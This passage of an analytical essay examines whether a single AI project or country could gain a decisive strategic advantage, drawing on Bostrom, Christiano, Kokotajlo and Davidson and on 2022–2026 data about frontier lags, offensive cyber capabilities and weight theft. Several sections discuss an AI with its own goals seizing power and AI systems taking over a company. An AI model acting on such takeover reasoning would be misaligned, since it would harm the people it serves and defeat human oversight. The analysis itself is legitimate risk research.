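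To explain why progress might speed up like this, he gives a simple model in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system further. Suppose human effort alone doubles an AI's ability every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI's own effort equals the human effort, and it keeps growing as the AI improves. If the difficulty also keeps falling as it did before, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times as capable just under 18 months after the crossover.

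Under the same equation, if two projects follow this path six months apart, the leader is only about 26% more capable before either reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold, its competitor is at roughly four times its own crossover level, so the leader is about 260 times as capable, although it is still six months ahead.

This result depends on the assumption that improvement gets easier as the AI gets better. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the work, its ability grows exponentially and a six-month lead always gives the same percentage advantage. If the difficulty rises fast enough, that percentage advantage shrinks. Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration and said nobody knew how the difficulty would change, though he thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one. Grace added that most improvement before the crossover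 comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that it is improving at a similar speed.

Theft could close the gap at any stage. One of her readers asked why a government that was monitoring the leading project could not take its code and run it. Another reader replied that the government might take time to accept that its own approach had lost, and that code written for one set of machines might not run well on another. These delays sound like weeks or months, which would matter in a fast takeoff but hardly in a slow one. Bostrom replied that copying gets harder when a follower is too far behind to understand what it has taken, and that a strong enough leader could stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. If an AI did its own research, competitors would also have no unhappy employees to hire away.

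Bostrom could not rule out a lone hacker pulling ahead, and he wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer. A lone hacker is now a much less plausible developer of the most capable systems, which need large numbers of specialised chips. The need for those chips also makes the leading projects easier for a government to find. Bostrom expected a state that noticed a project close to takeoff to nationalise it, or to steal or destroy it if it was in another country. In that case the leader would probably be a government, even if someone else had written the software.

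### Why an AI might not hold back

Bostrom argued that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would probably have fewer reasons to hold back than the United States had during its atomic monopoly.

One reason is appetite for risk. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt more than the extra money would help. Similarly, no normal state would risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would be indifferent to both bets, and would accept them if the odds were slightly better.

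People also obey rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefits, and they often hesitate because revolutions rarely turn out as their leaders promised. An AI might have no such rules, and it might predict the consequences of a takeover well enough to be confident about them.

Bostrom's most interesting reason is that conspirators have to fear each other. If a hundred people could seize power together, sixty of them could exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty could exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules. An AI acting as a single agent would not have this problem. With less bloody weapons, it would also avoid the consequences that deterred Truman and Eisenhower.

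Not all of this applies to people who use AI. A president with a superintelligent adviser would still have human attitudes to risk and probably some human scruples. The adviser might reduce the president's uncertainty and the cost of an attack, and AI systems might replace some of the conspirators. Those changes would make a power grab more tempting to someone who already wants one, but they wouldn't make anyone start wanting one. Bostrom's case is therefore considerably stronger for an AI acting on its own goals than for a human government, and even for an AI it depends on the goals its developers have trained into it.

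### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano mainly objected to the idea of a sudden jump. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's scenario. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so even a four-year doubling would be the fastest growth in history.

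Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would still be extremely valuable, so companies would already be using it and investing heavily in the next one. By the time the best system arrived, many others would be almost as good. Christiano did not think the comparison between humans and chimpanzees refuted this. He argued that evolution did not select for the ability to do science, so easy improvements may have gone unmade for a long time. AI developers are less likely to overlook such improvements because they want to build useful systems and could get rich by doing so.

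If Christiano is right, the leader's competitors can defend themselves with AI that is only a little worse, and buy or steal whatever they lack. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* later criticised people who dismissed fast takeoff but still insisted that their own country must win a race. It argued that if AI is like electricity or cars, a country that falls behind can steal the technology and catch up.

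Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes another possibility, in which AI improves gradually for years until it is a little below human ability, then crosses some threshold and improves explosively. People would have plenty of warning that AI was important, but their experience with weaker systems might not help them with the new kind. Competitors would have AI too, though perhaps not good enough to matter. According to Grace's guide, Christiano himself saw a related possibility. If people suddenly discovered that AI research was worth far more than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then have 90%. This could happen only if people had not anticipated the change. He thought it was not too likely, and that clearer communication and better decisions could make it much less likely.

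Drexler had meanwhile become sceptical about sudden takeoff. In a remark quoted on Issawiki, he called it extremely implausible that high-level AI would arrive before AI that a clever, well-funded group could use to gain a decisive advantage. On this view, whether a machine can redesign itself matters less, because a state might become dominant with systems that excel at a few military or industrial tasks and depend on people for the rest.

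Both sides assumed that the leader could choose between selling its discoveries and keeping them. Hoffman argues that if selling or renting out a better algorithm is the most profitable way to use it, competitors can buy nearly the best AI available and no one gets far ahead. Secrecy might not help much either, because rediscovering something known to work is often quicker than exploring the unknown. But if the leader could earn more by using its AI to improve itself than by renting it to customers, and each improvement made the next more valuable, the leader would have good reason to stop selling. Grace expects one option to be obviously better at the time, and observes that a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of taking over the world.

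### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo tried to show that one project might take over even if Christiano was right about the speed of takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he accepted Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times as fast. He then argued as follows:

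1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years.
3. A leading AI project could get that far ahead and stay there.
4. So there is at least a 30% chance that one project will be able to take over the world, even in a slow takeoff.

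For the first step, Kokotajlo relied mainly on weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. He admitted that he was no historian, and his estimate is probably too confident. Germany imported most of its oil in 1939, and the world produced much less oil in 1910. Winning battles is also easier than governing more than 1.5 billion people. The claim is not absurd, though, since the European empires ruled hundreds of millions of people with fairly small armies.

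For the third step, he imagined projects that make discoveries and either publish them or keep them secret. Each project can use its own secrets and everything that anyone has published. The project with the most secrets therefore knows the most, even if everyone else together makes discoveries faster. He was answering people who said a project could get ahead only by out-researching the rest of the world.

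The obvious objection is that secrets leak. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, yet in 1789 Samuel Slater left for America having memorised the design of a cotton-spinning machine. Kokotajlo replied that one company can keep secrets much more easily than a whole economy. He also thought that spying would not become 10 or 100 times faster just because research did, and noted that the Soviet Union needed four years to build its bomb despite having spies inside the American project. Money was less of an obstacle, since DeepMind's parent company kept funding it even though it had never made a profit.

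Another objection is that the followers could share their discoveries with each other and shut out the leader. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. But a coalition of many governments, each with a veto, would be very different from one company or one ruler.

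He ended with a scenario in which the leader is a year ahead and leaks reduce this to six months. He said that those six months would equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the speed of the Industrial Revolution. With a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. Reaching the necessary 30 years would require progress at least 60 times as fast.

Within a few months, Kokotajlo himself found a much bigger mistake in the third step, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). A project's lead can be measured in two ways. Its idea lead is the number of discoveries it has that its rivals lack. Its clock-time lead is how long its rivals will need to reach its current position. He had shown that the idea lead would tend to grow, and had mistakenly assumed that the clock-time lead would therefore last.

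Suppose the field makes 100 discoveries a year, and the leading project has 100 undisclosed discoveries, which put it about a year ahead. Then AI makes everyone ten times as productive, so the field makes 1,000 discoveries a year. The leader's 100 secret discoveries now give it a lead of about five weeks. At that speed, Kokotajlo's argument requires a lead of three years, or 3,000 secret discoveries, and the leader has a thirtieth of that number.

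Faster progress therefore does not reduce the number of secrets the leader needs. Thirty years of progress at the old speed amounts to 3,000 discoveries, whether the field now makes them in three years or in less than four months. Acceleration helps the leader only if it makes a large share of the new discoveries itself and keeps them secret.

Kokotajlo illustrated this with two cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If both accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from published research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader still gains a little distance, but the time between them becomes much shorter.

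Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought one company could probably take over if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example above, with research ten times as fast, a company that made 30% of all discoveries and kept them secret would add 300 a year and need ten years to reach 3,000. With research a hundred times as fast, it would need one year. A company that made 10% of the discoveries would need thirty years at the slower speed and three at the faster one. His claim is therefore plausible if research becomes at least 30 times as fast, or if the company's early secrets help it make later discoveries faster. The company would also have to keep its secrets for the whole period, which is much easier for one year than for ten.

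One commenter suggested that pulling ahead might be easier than in the past, since research could speed up much more than spying, hiring and gossip. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was not sure it would be enough. Another commenter asked whether the ability to take over depended on a project's lead in ideas rather than its lead in clock time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and said a better model would probably start from that assumption.

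The correction also brought him closer to Christiano, who had agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily but doubted that a company could. Whether one country could outgrow the others depends on growth across its whole economy, not just on research in one laboratory. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government, because it might gain control of it from inside through lobbying, political campaigns and some dirty tricks. He usually imagined that AI systems would have taken over the company first.

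The correction makes the dispute depend on partly measurable factors, such as how much progress comes from one developer and how long its competitors take to catch up. A gap of a few months, like the one between today's leading AI companies, could be decisive or trivial, depending on how those companies share the discoveries they make in that time.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 essay, "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover", Kokotajlo argued that a group might not need a 30-year lead in technology to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 with forces of at most a few thousand, which gave Portugal a powerful position in Indian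 Ocean trade. All three had better weapons or ships than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. They also had experience of similar campaigns and were skilled at exploiting local conflicts.

Writers on nanotechnology had used the Inca example before. *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* attributes Spain's victory to advanced technology, though historians give technology a smaller role. It concludes that a country without molecular manufacturing could not resist even a small enemy that had it.

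Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) emphasises the local people who did much of the fighting. Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that the Aztecs had failed to conquer. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs defeated. Cortés had also gained reinforcements in 1520, when the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with perhaps a thousand men to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited most of his army.

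Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. In Peru an epidemic, possibly also smallpox, probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir several years before Pizarro's attack. Two of Huayna Capac's other sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when Pizarro arrived. The empire had no settled government, and many of its subject peoples were glad to help Pizarro.

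A reader of Grace's guide objected as early as 2014 that the conquerors had local allies, and Kokotajlo later replied that an AI would have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human governments and control the winner by the end. This is a good answer to the claim that a small force cannot conquer a large state, but it changes what the precedents show, because a force that needs allies depends on their choices. Cortés would probably have died in Mexico if the Tlaxcalans had joined the Aztecs in 1519.

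Afonso's campaigns are the best reply to the argument about disease, because people in Asia had long been exposed to the same infections as Europeans, and the climate killed many of the Portuguese. But he conquered much less, taking ports that his ships could supply and defend and leaving the large inland states of India alone. Attacks on Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513 failed, and merchants were still shipping spices through the Red Sea decades later. His campaigns show that a small force with better ships can control important points on a trade network, but not that it can rule the countries around it.

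The three conquerors are also famous because they succeeded. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with similar weapons and led about 300 men inland, of whom four survived. Surprise also helped the conquerors, but only at first. By 1536 the Incas had learned to trap Spanish horsemen in narrow valleys and roll boulders down on them. They besieged the Spaniards in Cusco for months, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. A modern government that had watched AI develop for years would be harder to surprise than Atahualpa was, unless the final stage of development went very fast.

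Even the successful conquerors found it hard to keep what they had won. The Spanish Crown soon put its own officials in charge of Mexico. Pizarro quarrelled with his partner Diego de Almagro over who should rule Cusco, and after Pizarro's brother had Almagro executed, Almagro's supporters killed Pizarro in 1541. Another of Pizarro's brothers, Gonzalo, seized Peru a few years later. The king's representative arrived without an army and offered pardons to anyone who changed sides. In 1548, as the two forces faced each other outside Cusco, most of Gonzalo's soldiers defected, and he was beheaded the next day.

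## 2022–2026: how fast AI capability spreads from its first developer

Researchers have been able to measure how long an AI company can stay ahead since the chatbot boom began with ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Then Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and no model since has stayed ahead for 100 days. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, typically for about seven weeks.

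Companies stay ahead longer than their models do, because the next leader often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. But the index counts even tiny differences in score as leads. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 missed first place in June 2026 with a score of 161.0, against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released 47 days earlier. That difference is well within the margin of error.

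The leading companies were still close together in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October, and that Google was closer to them than it had been since February. The gap between countries is larger than the gap between companies. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

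### How far behind the open-weight models are

The leading companies are still a handful of actors, but a capability reaches everyone with suitable hardware once an open-weight model has it. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and identified the most recent leading model that was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

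"Not clearly better" is a test that is generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score, the gap would be six months. Epoch gives two other reasons its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

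Official testers have found longer gaps. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch's scores for individual models show a similar gap. V4 Pro scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. In July CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was comparable overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2.

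*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures on how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Some open models are ahead on particular tasks. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. It also reports that the company behind a rival index had rebuilt it so that developers could not train on most of the questions, which is a reason to be cautious about any catch-up on public tests.

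Skill at breaking into computers would help an actor seize power more than skill at financial research would. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill with 70 short tasks and with simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. One network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older than itself on the short tasks, and one almost seven months older on The Last Ones. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

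It's not clear that the gap is still narrowing. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. It used a different set of tests, so the two results do not show a trend.

How fast AI capability spreads depends heavily on what counts as catching up, as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed The Last Ones, a multi-step test, in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before. On average, though, it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's software, the best models were able to run any code on the target machine in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

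### What a lag is worth

The significance of a lag in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months. The ratio of the leader's task length to a follower's is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). The last column of the table below is hypothetical.

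| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.6 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 5.3 times | 128 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 17 times | about 4,100 times |

At present, the leader's model can do tasks perhaps two to five times as long as the best open-weight model can. That is valuable, but a follower can often make up for it by splitting a job into shorter pieces or making more attempts. If attempts are independent, ten runs of Kimi K3 against The Last Ones have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Repeated attempts work there because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. At a real bank or ministry, early failures might alert the defenders.

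Kokotajlo's correction assumed that followers speed up as much as the leader. The table's hypothetical column instead shows a case in which progress speeds up but followers still need four months to catch up. A lead that looks modest today would then become enormous. The size of future leads therefore depends heavily on whether copying would speed up along with research.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

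An unusually clear test of exclusive access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access to companies whose software much of the world depends on, including Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations. The participants were meant to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

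The model could do things that no other known model could. In one of Anthropic's own tests, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, whereas the company's previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In AISI's tests, the model became the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

On 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI found that it could also complete The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds twice from one that succeeds three times. According to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had solved the network by late July, two of them in six or seven of ten attempts. They also reported that Kimi K3 had solved it 100 days after the announcement.

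Anthropic's true lead could have been longer or shorter than sixteen days, because Glasswing partners were using Mythos before the announcement and OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. The two companies were working along similar lines with similar resources, and they reached about the same level of capability within weeks of each other without OpenAI copying Mythos. Limiting access to a model can delay people who want to use or imitate it, but it does not slow a competitor who is already close to matching it.

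The partners used their early access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. An attacker who made the same discoveries would have had around 1,500 possible ways to break into systems. Mythos's short lead is therefore only partly reassuring. A few weeks of exclusive access would be too short to build an army or outgrow a rival economy, but it could be long enough for a large cyberattack.

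Publishing a fix for a security flaw can help others exploit that flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It used them to build working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, the model's developer, held back the weights while it finished safety work.

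OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, selling it widely from September 2026 but restricting the public version so that it refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Later, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

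Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI withheld one set of abilities from most of its customers. OpenAI's approach lets more people benefit, but it also makes an imbalance harder to see. Two people can use what looks like the same model while only one of them has the withheld abilities, and the company decides who gets them. Outsiders who compare public models will miss this kind of advantage.

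### How capability spreads

Publication has probably been the most important channel. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public 2017 paper. Even an announcement without technical details can help competitors. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning but said that training the model to reason at length before answering had greatly improved its results. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and method. The Soviet physicists had similarly benefited from knowing that an atomic bomb could work.

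People who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta, whose latest models had disappointed, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other companies, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. Its next major model came out in April 2026 and scored about the same on Epoch's index as one that OpenAI had released four months earlier. The recruits and heavy spending on chips together brought Meta close to the leading developers within a year.

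Another channel is distillation, in which a developer sends a better model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, because it competes with these companies and has argued for tighter controls on chip sales to China, but the figures it gave are specific.

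Distillation is a cheap way to improve a model, but it is not enough to build one. If each of those exchanges had 2,000 tokens, they came to 32 billion tokens, of which DeepSeek's share was small because it accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times the total from all the exchanges. A developer that relies on distillation will tend to stay behind because it has to wait until the better model is on sale. It could not distil a model that its owner never lets outsiders use.

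A follower that stole a model's weights would have the whole model at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which an ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second could transfer in a little over two hours. A 2024 report by the think tank RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would require new security technology and government help. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

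Stolen weights do not include the knowledge of how to make the next model, so a thief who wants that knowledge has to get it from documents or people. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with Chinese technology companies.

### What slows it down

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and its allies have restricted sales of the machines that make them. The US government has loosened and tightened the rules several times, and smugglers have evaded them. Chinese developers have had less computing power than American ones throughout, which probably explains part of their seven-month lag.

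The lag has not grown into years, partly because matching an existing model takes less computation than developing the first one. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 10 trillion trillion calculations to train V4 Pro, compared with 66 trillion trillion for GPT-5, which has nearly the same score. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but if it is roughly right, DeepSeek needed about a seventh of the computation eight months later. Open models can also cost less to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. Export controls can delay followers, but they have not stopped any from matching the previous year's best models.

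Companies can also keep a model to themselves. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. During those months, outsiders would have thought AI companies were much more evenly matched than they were. The biggest weakness in the evidence is that every figure for days at the top or months behind depends on release dates, and so could miss a large private lead. Commercial pressure limits such leads for now, because a company that doesn't sell its best model gives up revenue it needs for the next one.

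### Why equal models need not mean equal power

Suppose two companies have identical models, but one has a million chips and the other has ten thousand. The first can run a hundred times as many copies, so if the models can do the work of engineers, it has a hundred times as many AI engineers. It can also run more experiments and train a larger successor, so the companies' models may not stay identical for long.

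The chips are much more concentrated than the knowledge. Stead and Hobbs found that Nvidia dominates sales, TSMC dominates manufacturing, and three companies control most of the computing power. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the capacity of the world's known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% in China, though its list covered only 10 to 20% of total capacity.

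This concentration puts several companies in a position to block each other. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. Nvidia designs chips but relies on TSMC to make them, and TSMC relies on ASML's machines. A company that tried to take over the world with its AI would need its suppliers' cooperation, at least until it could replace them. But most of these companies are American or depend on American technology, and the US government can give orders to many of them at once, so the division of the industry protects people much less from a president than from a company's leader.

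Some engineers hope to train AI models on scattered computers instead of in large data centres. This is difficult because the chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step, which requires connections far faster than the internet. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps and then shares a summary. This reduced communication about 500-fold in their experiments. A year later, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters using machines on three continents.

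Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest scattered training runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional ones. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about five-fold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years. They are unlikely to continue, because early growth from a tiny base is easy, and later growth would require volunteers or investors to provide as much hardware as the richest companies in the world. Collecting even a hundredth of a leading company's computing power would be a remarkable achievement, and the company could still train a much larger model.

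People with ordinary hardware get older capabilities fairly soon. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year or less before. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete currently doubles every four months, so a model a year behind can complete tasks one-eighth as long. Such a model can still do a great deal of useful work, but its owner has one card, while the leading companies have hundreds of thousands of much better ones.

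### Whether leaks would stop once AI does the research

All this spreading has happened while people were doing most of the research. In a 2025 exchange with Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, Kokotajlo argued that it would nearly stop once AI took over the research. As in his 2019 essay, he expected people to leak and spy at their usual speed. If AI made research a hundred times as fast, a rival's engineers would still need months to take apart a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. The number of people who knew the important secrets would also fall towards zero, because the research teams would be made up of AI systems, and rivals could not place human spies in them. Kokotajlo also expected a leader with much better AI to be much harder to hack.

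Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought they accounted for only a small part of the spread and that selling and publishing mattered more. He also thought the leader would have good reason to keep selling. He asked why copying should be slower than inventing, since a copier starts with clues and could use AI too. They turned out to be imagining different situations, as Kokotajlo assumed that the followers had only human engineers, while Davidson assumed they had AI nearly as good as the leader's.

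Their views moved closer when they considered a follower whose AI was six months behind. Davidson estimated that in a very fast takeoff, this gap might give the leader the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He accepted that a country using the older AI might then copy too slowly to catch up, but he thought it could recover if the burst of software progress ended and building factories and robots took many more years.

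The record so far is only a weak test of whether copying speeds up when progress does. On Epoch's index, the best models improved by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by at least 13 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. If copying had sped up in proportion, the lag of open-weight models should have shrunk by roughly a quarter. Instead, it grew from three months to four. This is closer to Kokotajlo's prediction that copying takes a fairly fixed amount of time. But progress sped up only a little, the difference between three and four months may be noise, and export controls or greater secrecy could also have kept the lag from shrinking.

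Mythos and GPT-5.5 point to a gap in his argument. Stopping leaks helps a leader only against competitors who depend on them, and OpenAI matched Anthropic within weeks without needing a leak. If two or three companies start automating research at almost the same time, perfect secrecy would not leave one of them alone in the lead. They might still end up further apart than they look today, because at a hundred times the present speed, a 16-day gap would equal more than four years of progress at today's pace.

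Automation would also make the remaining leaks more serious. A spy who recruits one researcher today gets part of what that person knows, but someone who stole the weights of an automated researcher would get the whole research team and could run as many copies as their chips allowed. The leader's AI might guard the weights very well, but it would have to do so from the beginning, because someone who stole them early could speed up their own research in the same way. Human control of the system would also require some people to know what it was doing, and any of them could leak. To prevent all human leaks, the leader would have to exclude everyone able to check whether the AI was still following orders.

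Kokotajlo is therefore probably right that automation would close some of the channels that have kept leads short, especially hiring and conversation between researchers. It could also close the more important ones, depending on choices the leading company has not yet had to make, such as whether to keep selling its best model. Selling the model exposes it to distillation and gives customers nearly the same tools as the company has, but if the company stops, it loses the income, and its competitors and government learn that it has something worth taking.

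## 2024–2026: whether one country could outgrow or disarm the others

Kokotajlo had argued that technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could be enough to conquer the world. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that superintelligence could give a country that kind of lead within a few years. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that countries that have superintelligence would hold "complete dominance over those who don't".

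Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then give as large an advantage as the coalition had, and a lead of a few months might do the same if AI improved fast enough.

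Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar estimate of the speed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but they expect less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Weapons development is partly such a field, because countries have to test new weapons and then build thousands of them. The Gulf War is also better evidence about winning battles than about controlling a country. The coalition left Saddam Hussein in power, and after American forces removed him in 2003, they spent years fighting insurgents. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner still has to show that superintelligence could defeat them, as he thinks it could. A country might also come to dominate the others without fighting, by becoming much richer than all of them combined.

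### How a small lead could grow

Tom Davidson, who had debated with Kokotajlo whether technology would keep spreading once AI did the research, examined this peaceful route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argued that AI could make large economies grow faster than small ones, and that a country could take resources nobody owns yet, especially in space. He called both arguments speculative.

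Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy keeps the same proportional lead over another that grows at the same rate. If one economy is 10% larger than another and both double every 30 years, it will still be 10% larger in a century. Economies that start at sizes A and B grow to A·e^(gt) and B·e^(gt) after t years, where g is their shared growth rate, so their ratio is always A/B.

Davidson thinks AI could change this by letting a country turn output into workers. A rich country can't quickly produce more people now. If AI systems and robots could do nearly all work, it could spend its output on building more of them, and they would produce more output and do more research. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

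In his model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output then follows 1/(T − t), where t is time in years and T is the moment at which output would become infinite. An economy that starts larger has an earlier T. Suppose T is 10 for the leader and 11 for the follower, so the leader starts 10% larger.

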